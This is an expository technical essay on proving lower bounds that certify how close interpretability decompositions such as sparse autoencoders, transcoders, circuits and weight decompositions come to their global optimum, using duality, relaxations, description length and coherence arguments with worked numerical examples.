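# Certifying that an interpretability decomposition is close to globally optimal

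## Decompositions, lower bounds and certificates

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A language model passes each word or word fragment through a stack of layers, and each layer uses learned numbers, the *weights*, to turn one long list of numbers, the *activations*, into another. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers look for a *decomposition*, which describes the activations, the weights or the graph of computations as a combination of simpler parts. They find decompositions by training or by search and, other things equal, prefer simpler ones, though "simpler" has several meanings.

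Neither training nor search proves that a much sparser decomposition does not exist. Proving this requires a *certificate*, an object anyone can check that shows no allowed decomposition has an objective value below a stated number, called a *lower bound*. Mathematicians have produced certificates for other optimisation problems for decades, and most of the ideas needed here come from that work. Very few people have tried to certify a decomposition of a neural network.

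### Dictionaries, circuits and split weights

The most common kind of decomposition starts from activations. Write $x$ for the activations at one layer on one input. The hope is that

$$x \approx Dz + b,$$

where the columns of the matrix $D$, the *dictionary*, are fixed directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and the *code* $z$ lists how strongly each direction is present in this input. The dictionary usually has many more columns than $x$ has entries, but nearly all entries of $z$ are zero on any one input. One direction together with its strength on each input is a *feature*. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a description. Its encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder multiplies the code by $D$ to rebuild $x$.

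A *transcoder* has the same shape and a different target: it imitates a layer of the model instead of rebuilding the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this for MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b.$$

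One transcoder feature in the small model GPT-2 appears to respond to Polish surnames. Transcoders can be very wide, with 163,840 features each in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked at 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial share of the active features in late layers closely match single neurons of the original layer, so some transcoder features may not be new discoveries.

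A *circuit* keeps the network's own components and throws most of them away. Treat the network as a graph $G$ whose nodes are neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) or larger blocks. A circuit $C$ is a subset of $G$ that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task while the remaining components sit at fixed or substitute values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use several tests of whether a circuit is faithful, one of which is

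$$\|f_C(x \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a chosen region.}$$

Here $f_G$ is the whole network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it held at the values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the error the researcher will tolerate. The quantity to minimize is usually the circuit's size.

*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

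$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where each term reads one direction from the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. There may be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. The terms should add up to the original weights, few of them should matter on any one input, and the rest should be removable in any combination without changing the output. The method has reached a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An earlier version, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turns such requirements into separate penalties and minimises a weighted sum of them. What counts as the cheapest decomposition therefore depends on weights that the researcher picked.

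### The SAE objective, and where training stops

SAEs have the objective that is easiest to write down. Given activations $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the standard problem is

$$\min_{D,\,b,\,z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(N)}} \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|Dz^{(i)}+b-x^{(i)}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z^{(i)}\|_1\Big)\quad \text{subject to } z^{(i)}\ge 0,\ \|d_j\|_2=1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. It is used in place of L0, the number of non-zero entries, which is much harder to optimise. The most popular current variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each code. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies this objective, apart from a factor of two in $\lambda$, and explains the constraints. If the columns $d_j$ did not have fixed length, an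 optimiser could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every column and halving every code. The codes are non-negative because each feature is assumed to contribute in one direction only.

In this formula the codes are free, meaning that they can be any non-negative list of numbers. A real SAE has to compute its codes with the encoder in one pass, so it can produce fewer codes. This difference makes one experiment hard to interpret. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) compares SAEs trained on data with 256 known features against a theorem about the best dictionary for two features and free codes. The trained dictionaries did not look like the theorem's optimum, but this does not show that training missed its own optimum, because the theorem concerns a different problem. A lower bound for free codes still holds for every SAE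 with this objective on the same data, because the free version allows every code that an encoder can compute.

Whether training finds the best solution depends a good deal on convexity. A cost is *convex* if the midpoint between any two solutions never costs more than the average of the two. On a convex problem every *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves, is also a *global optimum*, one that no allowed solution beats. The SAE problem is not convex, and a swap is enough to show it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary. Take two inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a dictionary with exactly those two columns. Each input uses one feature at strength 1, and the reconstruction error is zero. Now swap the columns, and swap the entries of the codes to match. The cost is the same. But average the two solutions and both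 columns become $(½,½)$, both codes become $(½,½)$, and both inputs come back as $(½,½)$. The L1 penalty has not moved, while the squared error on each input has gone from 0 to ½. (The averaged columns are shorter than 1. Allowing any length up to 1 makes room for them and does not change the optimal cost.)

Dictionary learning is convex in either the dictionary or the codes when the other is fixed. *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017) describes the usual heuristic based on this property, which alternates between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and solving for the dictionary with the codes fixed. Even if every step solves its subproblem exactly, the procedure can get stuck at a solution that is not globally optimal.

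Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of this with the same two inputs. Their SAE keeps only the strongest feature on each input and has no L1 penalty. Its first neuron fires on both inputs, and its second never fires (a "dead" neuron). The SAE returns $(½,½)$ both times, for a total squared error of 1, when 0 is possible. The gradient is zero, and small changes do not help because, as long as only the first neuron fires, both reconstructions lie on one line through the origin, and every such line leaves a total squared error of at least 1. Reducing the error would require the second neuron to fire, but its weights get no gradient.

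Tang and colleagues also prove that such points are common. Whenever an encoder can sort the true features into groups, with one neuron per group and at least two features sharing a neuron, some solution with that grouping has a positive error. Neither a small change to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone improves that solution. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate when features are very rare, so it does not transfer directly to every real SAE. The result is consistent with those of other papers. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves that for some data of dimension $d$ the SAE loss has $2^d$ distinct local minimisers, and *Dictionary learning* (2018) found stable wrong answers for an older family of algorithms.

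Something similar seems to happen at a realistic size. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 features on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Resetting the dead neurons during training gave a lower final loss than leaving them alone, so the ordinary run had stopped above the optimum. We can't determine how far above from this experiment, because nobody knows how close the improved run came to the optimum. Repeating the training does not settle it either. As Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, different runs are likely to end in different dictionaries.

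### Why one good solution proves only half

Suppose a training run ends with a decomposition whose loss is 10. This proves that the optimal loss is at most 10, and anyone can check it by recomputing the loss. If a second run reaches 9, the optimum is at most 9. A thousand more runs that all end at 9 prove nothing more, since there could still be a decomposition with a loss of 4 that none of them came near. Proving that no decomposition has a loss below 9 requires an argument that covers all of the infinitely many possible dictionaries and sets of codes.

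A network with 300 components has $2^{300}$ possible circuits, too many to check one by one. A faster method is to delete components one at a time until every further deletion breaks the behaviour, but this establishes only a local optimum. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network of six components and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network combines its components by exclusive-or, under which two equal values cancel, and its output is $x_2$. The first component computes $x_2$, and the second and third both compute $x_1$. Those three together are a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. The first component alone is also faithful, because the other two cancel each other, but reaching it from the larger circuit requires deleting both of them at once.

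Some lower bounds are trivial to prove. Both terms of the SAE objective are non-negative, so no SAE has a loss below zero. That bound is a valid certificate but a useless one. A certificate's usefulness depends on the *optimality gap*, the difference between the loss of the decomposition found and the proved lower bound. The decomposition's loss can exceed the true optimum by at most this much. If the loss is 9 and the bound is 8.5, any better decomposition would reduce the loss by no more than 0.5. If the bound were 0 instead, the gap alone would not be enough to tell whether the decomposition is poor or the bound is loose.

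### Three constraints, then forty-five

A small covering problem shows how a proof can deal with all alternatives together. Suppose a network has three components, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher has tested it on three inputs. On the first, every faithful circuit needs at least one of $a$ and $b$; on the second, at least one of $b$ and $c$; on the third, at least one of $a$ and $c$. (Each pair is a *blocking set*: every faithful circuit must contain at least one of its members.) Let $a$ equal 1 if the circuit includes that component and 0 if not, and likewise for $b$ and $c$. Then

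$$a+b\ge 1,\qquad b+c\ge 1,\qquad a+c\ge 1.$$

Every component appears twice on the left, so adding the three lines gives $2(a+b+c)\ge 3$, or $a+b+c\ge 1.5$. The number of components is a whole number, so a circuit needs at least two. Two are enough, since $a$ and $b$ together meet all three requirements. The lower-bound argument rules out every circuit with fewer than two components without checking them individually.

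The argument doesn't use the fact that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are whole numbers until the rounding at the end, so up to that point it would also hold if a circuit could include half a component. Allowing fractions of components gives a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows everything the original allows and more. Extra options cannot raise the minimum, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the optimum of the original. Here the relaxed optimum is exactly 1.5, achieved by including half of each component. The SAE objective with free codes is also a relaxation, because it drops the restriction that the encoder must produce the codes.

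The constraints can be added with any non-negative weights, not only equal ones, as long as the weights that fall on any one component total at most 1. The sum of the weights is then a lower bound on the size of the circuit. Weights of ½, ½ and ½ give a bound of 1.5, while weights of 1, 0 and 0 give a valid but weaker bound of 1. Finding the best weights is the *dual problem*, and Oveis Gharan's lecture slides, *LP Duality*, introduce duality as a search for good multipliers. The weights are the certificate, and a sceptic can check them with a few additions, without trusting the software that found them.

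The same idea works far beyond covering problems. To minimise $f_0(x)$ subject to constraints $f_i(x)\le 0$, pick weights $y_i\ge 0$ and compute

$$g(y)=\min_x\Big(f_0(x)+\sum_i y_i f_i(x)\Big).$$

At any allowed $x$ the added terms are zero or negative, so $g(y)$ cannot exceed the objective value of any allowed solution. This property, called *weak duality*, does not require convexity, so in principle it applies to dictionary learning too. But $g(y)$ is itself a minimum over every $x$, and it yields a proof only if someone can compute that minimum or bound it from below. This is trivial in the covering problem, but for a dictionary and its codes together it may be as hard as the original problem.

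A valid lower bound can also be far below the true minimum. If there are ten components and every pair is a blocking set, there are 45 constraints, and each component appears in nine of them. Adding the constraints shows that nine times the total must be at least 45, so the bound is 5. The true minimum is 9, because leaving out any two components leaves their own pair uncovered. A nine-component circuit would therefore be optimal, but its certificate would have a gap of 4. No other weighting of the constraints gives a better bound, because assigning each component a value of 1/2 satisfies all 45 constraints with a total of exactly 5.

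For $n$ components, the relaxation gives $n/2$, while the true minimum is $n-1$. When each constraint involves a pair of components, the true minimum is at most twice the relaxed value. Oveis Gharan proves this by keeping every component whose relaxed value is at least ½. Each constrained pair must contain at least one such component, and rounding their values up to 1 at most doubles the total.

Adding constraints can close the gap. As shown above, any three of the ten components must together contribute at least two. There are 120 such triples, and each component belongs to 36 of them, so the total is at least 240/36, or about 6.7, which rounds up to 7. The same step with groups of four gives 8, but uses 210 constraints, compared with 45 for the first bound.

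## What "simpler" measures, and over which alternatives

A certificate for a decomposition proves a statement of this form:

$$\text{cost}(M)\ge L\quad\text{for every } M\in\mathcal M \text{ whose error on the inputs } \mathcal X \text{ is at most } \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the class of allowed decompositions. Until someone has fixed the cost, the class, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the inputs, there is nothing to prove, and a proof for one choice often fails for another. (In the SAE objective, $\lambda$ takes the place of a separate $\varepsilon$.)

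### Fewer features or a smaller sum

Take the activation vector $x=(1,1,1)$ and two dictionaries that both rebuild it exactly. The first consists of the three axis directions. Its code is $(1,1,1)$, so L0 and L1 are both 3. The second has two columns, $(4,1,1)/\sqrt{18}$ and $(-1,0,0)$. The first column needs strength $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.24$ to get the last two entries of $x$ right. This makes the first entry 4 instead of 1, and the second column, at strength 3, subtracts the excess. L0 is now 2 and L1 is about 7.24. The second dictionary is simpler by L0 but much worse by L1, because its two features have large strengths that mostly cancel, and only L1 depends on the strengths.

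The same conflict can occur within one dictionary, such as the one that combines all five columns. Its exact code with the lowest L1 uses $(4,1,1)/\sqrt{18}$ at about 1.06 and the second and third axes at 0.75 each, for a total of about 2.56. The vector $y=(0.56,1,1)$ certifies this. Its inner product with each column is at most 1, so its inner product with $x$, which is 2.56, cannot exceed the L1 of any non-negative code that rebuilds $x$. The certified code uses three features, but the same dictionary also allows an exact code with two, so a proof of L1-optimality does not rule out a code with fewer features.

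Neither measure accounts for the dictionary itself. A dictionary with the single column $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ beats both dictionaries above, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 1.73. With a million different inputs and a million columns, every input can have its own column, which gives an L0 of 1 for each and zero error. A useful lower bound on L0 therefore needs either a limit on the number of columns or a penalty on that number.

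### Counting bits

One way to set that price is to count the bits needed to send the description to somebody else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose this *description length* as a cost for SAEs. If a code has $L_0$ non-zero entries out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, then sending it takes at most roughly

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $\log_2 D$ is the price of saying which feature is meant. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on a typical token (a word or word fragment) and 7 bits per strength, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one column for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, but naming the column takes 1,999 bits, and the total is 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993 for this case, which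 is the product of the two terms in the bracket instead of their sum.) The sparsest of the three descriptions is not the shortest, even before anyone pays to send its enormous dictionary. The comparison is a little unfair to the other two, since they are exact and the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

Sparsity and description length can also conflict over a single feature. Suppose two properties, $A$ and $B$, are each present in half of all inputs, independently. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active, and the description takes 2 bits per input. Now split them into three features that never occur together: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. The average L0 falls to 0.75, but describing each feature separately now takes 2.43 bits in total. If instead $A$ and $B$ always occur together, splitting reduces L0 to 0.5 and the description to 1 bit. A certificate based on L0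 would favor the split in both cases, even though it lengthens the description in the first. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this kind of splitting lowers L0 if the two properties ever occur together, but shortens the description only if they are sufficiently correlated.

They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, with equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAE had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had features that looked like small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these two in width, and its features resembled pen strokes. This is one small dataset, but it suggests that interpretability researchers don't want the lowest possible L0.

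The same question arises for circuits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an attention head has 196,608 weights and an MLP neuron has 1,536, leaving out biases. A circuit of two heads is smaller than a circuit of ten neurons when measured by components, but more than 25 times larger when measured by weights. Even with a fixed way of counting, a *minimal* circuit can be defined in several ways. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The paper points out that these measures can rank explanations differently and regards the right one for interpretability as an open question.

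### Which description should be short?

Measuring simplicity in bits still requires choosing what the bits describe. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss three candidates. SAEs and similar methods search for short descriptions of the activations on each input, while their own method searches for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps from input to output, and they call the weight description only a proxy for this. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. A perfect certificate for their training objective would therefore certify optimality only for the proxy.

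It also matters whether the simplicity measure counts components per input or in total. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan raised this with Sharkey, who co-developed several methods for splitting weights. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Each input uses three components, but the two together use six, and the method they were discussing selects for few components per input. Sharkey replied that the total should be small too, and expected training to favour sharing components where possible. He may be right about training, but a lower bound can't rest on that expectation, because a proof that every input needs at least three components shows only that the total is at least three.

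Minimising only the number of components has a trivial solution, which is to leave all the weights in one component. Sharkey's method therefore also penalises each component's *rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which its matrices act. Sharkey called this a fairly reasonable notion of simplicity but was not fully happy with it.

### Why no certificate covers every description

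If the alternatives include descriptions of every kind, not just those in a chosen class, the natural measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the data. Any program that prints the data gives an upper bound, but proving that no description is shorter requires a lower bound, which has to exclude every shorter program, including ones that run for a long time and may never stop. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, and *Extending Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) notes the well-known fact that no algorithm gives lower bounds on it above some constant.

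Searching for a proof by ingenuity rather than by algorithm doesn't help either. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) proves that a set of axioms that takes $a$ bits to write down, and yields no false statements about complexity, cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above $a+c$, where the constant $c$ is the same for all sets of axioms. The argument uses a program that goes through every proof from the axioms in order and prints the first string proved to have complexity greater than the program's own length. The program contains the axioms and a fixed amount of search code, so its length is about $a+c$. If it printed a string, it would have produced something that no program of its length can produce. So the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists.

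The result is strange because nearly all strings are close to incompressible. Fewer than one in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits, because there are too few short programs. Yet no particular long string can be proved close to incompressible. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) describes the barrier as surprisingly low.

Chaitin took the barrier as a measure of how much information the axioms contain. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that it depends on the arbitrary choice of how to number programs, and shows that for any formal system some legitimate numbering brings the limit down to zero. This dispute makes little difference for certificates, because there is still a limit once the language and axioms are fixed, and a file of activations can be any length.

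A certificate over all descriptions would be of little use to interpretability, because a description can be very short without explaining anything. For example, a good way to compress a very large file of GPT-2 activations is to send GPT-2 and the text that produced them, from which the receiver can recompute the activations exactly. The text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, against 1,405 for the SAE's codes, and the weights need sending only once. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add the explanations up, which a linear decoder allows.

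So a certificate has to name a class of decompositions, and it applies only within that class. The choice of class can make a large difference. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with *blocks*, small groups of directions that switch on together, so that one block can represent a concept that varies in several ways. In the image model InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE features that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, but a single block of 16 directions covers every orientation. A proof that no SAE can represent these curves with fewer than, say, twenty features would not apply to the block.

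To test whether one block of 16 directions is simpler than twenty features, Fel and colleagues go back to counting bits. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Much of the saving comes from specifying which blocks are active instead of listing each direction separately. Naming 5 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 43 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 15 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 133 bits.

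Sometimes the class of alternatives is so large that it includes spurious decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that splits a network's weights into a separate component for each training input, plus one further component that makes the sum equal the original weights. Each input's component reproduces the network's output on that input and is used nowhere else. Every input then needs exactly one component, which is hard to improve on, but the result is a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude it by requiring that unused components be removable in any combination.

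That rule defines the class only once someone decides how strictly to enforce it. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals in their decomposition, 20 steps of search produced a divergence of 0.83 between the original and altered outputs, and 320 steps produced 40.2. Under the strictest version of the rule, with a small tolerance, their decomposition would not belong to the class, so its score would not be an upper bound on the optimum. They don't think full strictness is desirable, since in a toy case it also excludes decompositions they consider valid. They leave open how much robustness is enough, which a certificate would need to specify.

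### How much error is acceptable

With the three axis directions, representing $x=(1,1,1)$ takes three features when the permitted squared error is below 1. When it is exactly 1, two features are enough, because omitting one axis leaves a squared error of 1. At that tolerance, the two-column dictionary needs only one feature, because $(4,1,1)/\sqrt{18}$ at strength $\sqrt2$ also leaves a squared error of 1.

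For a real model, the acceptable error depends on what the activations are used for. Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations by rounding them more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the share of variance preserved fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. A proof that no dictionary with ten active blocks preserves 0.9 of the variance would matter for depth estimation but leave open whether ten blocks are enough for classification. For weight decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reporting a curve of description length against error, because a researcher who accepts more error can drop more components. Certifying the curve would require a lower bound on description length at each error tolerance of interest.

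Small changes in tolerance don't always matter. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies the related problem of which inputs to a fixed system can be removed without changing its decisions. In a toy example, a controller reads two binary hazard sensors. The best action is to brake if both read 0, steer if only the second reads 1, and continue if the first reads 1. The best action scores 4, 2 and 4 in these cases, and every other action scores 0. Identifying the best action requires both sensors. If any action scoring within $\varepsilon$ of the best is acceptable, the problem becomes which sensors are needed to determine the set of acceptable actions. Simas proves that these sensors stay the same while $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the best score and an inferior action's score in any case, which is 2 here. At $\varepsilon=4$, every action is acceptable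 in every case, so neither sensor is needed.

### Eleven blocks or fifteen

Even in this small example, the number of sensors the controller needs depends on which inputs are possible. If the sensors only ever read 00 or 11, the controller can use either one alone to decide whether to brake or continue. It needs both only if mixed readings are possible.

Simas found the same effect in a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. Each input image is cut into 16 patches, each with one of four brightness levels. The question is how few patches determine the tree's prediction, whether or not it is correct. On 510 distinct held-out images, Simas took every pair with different predictions and noted the patches on which the two images differ. Any selection has to keep at least one of those patches, or the two images could become indistinguishable. This gave 21,203 distinct requirements of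 the same covering type as the circuit constraints above. Nineteen of them implied all the rest, and an exhaustive check of the $2^{16}$ possible selections showed that 11 patches are enough and 10 are not.

Over all $4^{16}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, the minimum is 15. Each of the tree's 121 leaves covers a box of inputs with a single prediction, so Simas only had to compare boxes with different predictions. Four blocks absent from the selected set of 11 are necessary, because for each one, two inputs that differ only in that block get different predictions. Both minima are exact and apply to the same classifier.

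Some of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like handwriting, so 15 isn't necessarily the more relevant number. Someone who expects only ordinary digits might reasonably prefer a smaller set of inputs, but they would have to specify those inputs and repeat the audit, because 510 examples don't define "ordinary digits".

Adding inputs only adds requirements, so the proof that 10 blocks are too few on the held-out images also holds for every larger set that contains them, but the proof that 11 are enough does not. For an average loss such as the SAE objective, the guaranteed lower bound weakens as inputs are added. If the average loss over a thousand inputs is at least 8.5, the total is at least 8,500, and it stays at least 8,500 when a thousand more inputs are added. But the guaranteed average over all two thousand is only 4.25, because the new inputs might have zero loss.

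## Certificates for part of the problem: a fixed dictionary, and small changes to it

Proving a lower bound on an SAE's loss is much easier if the dictionary $D$ stays fixed. The remaining problem is convex and splits into a separate problem for each input, and a certificate for one input takes about as much compute as running the SAE on it.

### The best code for a fixed dictionary

Take one activation vector $x$, with the offset $b$ already subtracted. Its best code solves

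$$\min_{z\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The factor ½ keeps the algebra tidy and makes $\lambda$ half as large as in the SAE objective. Now pick any vector $\theta$ whose inner product with every column of $D$ is at most $\lambda$, or in matrix form $D^\top\theta\le\lambda$. Write $r=x-Dz$ for the residual of an arbitrary code. Since $\tfrac12\|r-\theta\|^2$ cannot be negative, $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ is at least $\theta^\top r-\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, and therefore

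$$\tfrac12\|r\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\ \ge\ \theta^\top x-\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2+\sum_j z_j(\lambda-d_j^\top\theta)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\|x\|^2-\tfrac12\|x-\theta\|^2 .$$

The second step drops the sum, whose terms are all non-negative, and rewrites the rest. The right-hand side does not depend on the code, so it is a lower bound for every code. The dual problem is to maximize this bound, which means finding the allowed $\theta$ closest to $x$.

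The residual of the best code solves the dual. Its inner product is exactly $\lambda$ with every active feature and at most $\lambda$ with the others, so setting $\theta=r$ makes both inequalities equalities and the gap zero. For a suboptimal code, the residual's largest inner product with a feature, $m$, may exceed $\lambda$. In that case, multiplying the residual by $\lambda/m$ gives an allowed $\theta$.

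Suppose the dictionary's columns are $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$, with $\lambda=0.4$ and $x=(1.6,0.8)$, and an encoder returns the code $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$. The residual is $(0.3,0.4)$, and the loss is $0.125+0.6=0.725$. The residual's inner products with the columns are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the second exceeds $\lambda$. Multiplying the residual by 0.8 gives $\theta=(0.24,0.32)$ and a lower bound of $0.64-0.08=0.56$ on the loss. The code's loss is therefore at most 0.165 above the minimum.

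The optimal loss is 0.7, at the code $(0.75,\,0.75,\,0)$, so the code accounts for only 0.025 of the gap and the loose bound for the rest. Re-optimising the first strength and then the second lowers the loss to 0.707 and raises the bound to 0.621. A second round gives a loss of 0.701 and a bound of 0.673. At the optimum the residual is $(0.4,0.2)$, which needs no rescaling and gives a bound of exactly 0.7.

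### What a trained encoder loses

With $D$ fixed, the bounds for separate inputs add up. If the average gap over a million tokens is 0.02, better codes for the same dictionary could lower the average loss by at most 0.02, and any larger improvement would require a different dictionary. The bound is practical to compute even for an SAE with 131,072 features, because it takes only one extra multiplication by $D^\top$ per token.

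The encoder's shortfall is called the *amortisation gap* because an SAE trains one function in advance instead of solving a new optimisation for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. Better training is not enough to close the gap for a standard SAE, whose encoder is one linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder cannot recover all sparse codes, even where an ideal method could.

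Three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, show why. Every point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as a non-negative combination of two of them. To report the strength of feature 2 correctly when features 1 and 2 are active, the encoder's second row must be perpendicular to $d_1$. When features 2 and 3 are active, it must be perpendicular to $d_3$. But in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and the output of a zero row doesn't depend on the input. Dorrell points out that a one-layer encoder can be exact when the dictionary's columns are orthogonal, but such a dictionary can't have more features than dimensions.

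O'Neill and colleagues also compared ways of computing codes on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active in each sample. With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising each code separately did best. The difference grew with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. On GPT-2 activations, whose true features are unknown, the encoder with a hidden layer reached a lower normalised error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active features (31 against 36). Each method learned its own dictionary there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. None of these numbers is an optimality gap, because correlation with the true codes is not the loss, and O'Neill and colleagues did not compute lower bounds.

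*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a trained dictionary frozen and replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower, greedy method that adds one feature at a time and refits the strengths. It measures the share of a language model's predictive performance that is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. For a very compressed dictionary, orthogonal matching pursuit raised this share by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best codes, so even better ones may exist.

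But better codes may do little to recover the true features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also kept trained SAE dictionaries and replaced the encoder, this time with FISTA, a standard algorithm for the convex problem above. On synthetic data, this barely improved recovery because the dictionary's columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm produced codes with a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size tested, up to 10,000 features.

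These results are compatible, since a wrong dictionary can still reconstruct activations well if its codes are good. But they limit how useful a certificate for fixed $D$ is to someone who wants the true features, because it could show a gap of nearly zero for every token while the dictionary is wrong. The evidence on real models is more mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an experiment on Pythia-160M in which slower, input-by-input inference made features more selective.

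### Counting features instead of adding strengths

A proof about L1 says little about L0. If no strength may exceed some cap, dividing the L1 bound by the cap gives a bound on the number of features, but strengths normally have no cap. Another approach uses the angles between features. Let $\mu$, the *coherence* of the dictionary, be the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. If a code rebuilds $x$ exactly with fewer than

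$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)$$

features, then it is the only exact code that sparse, and every other exact code uses more features.

To prove this, suppose two different codes both rebuild $x$, and let $h$ be their difference, so that $Dh=0$. Let $s$ be the number of non-zero entries of $h$, and let $h_j$ be the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the inner product of $Dh=0$ with $d_j$ shows that $h_j$ equals minus the sum of the other $s-1$ non-zero entries, each multiplied by a cosine of at most $\mu$ in absolute value. So $|h_j|\le(s-1)\mu|h_j|$, and therefore $s\ge 1+1/\mu$. The two codes together use at least $s$ features, so they can't both use fewer than $(1+1/\mu)/2$.

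Anyone can check this certificate by computing all the cosines. For 131,072 features that is about 8.6 billion pairs, which a graphics processor can handle. Unfortunately the guarantee is weak even for an ideal dictionary. The matrix of inner products between $N$ unit columns in $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to $N$, so the squares of its entries total at least $N^2/n$. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal and averaging over the rest gives

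$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}} .$$

For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.0154, and the guarantee holds for at most 33 active features. For the SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2, which has 16,896 features in 768 dimensions, the guarantee holds for at most 14, but the SAE used 36 on average.

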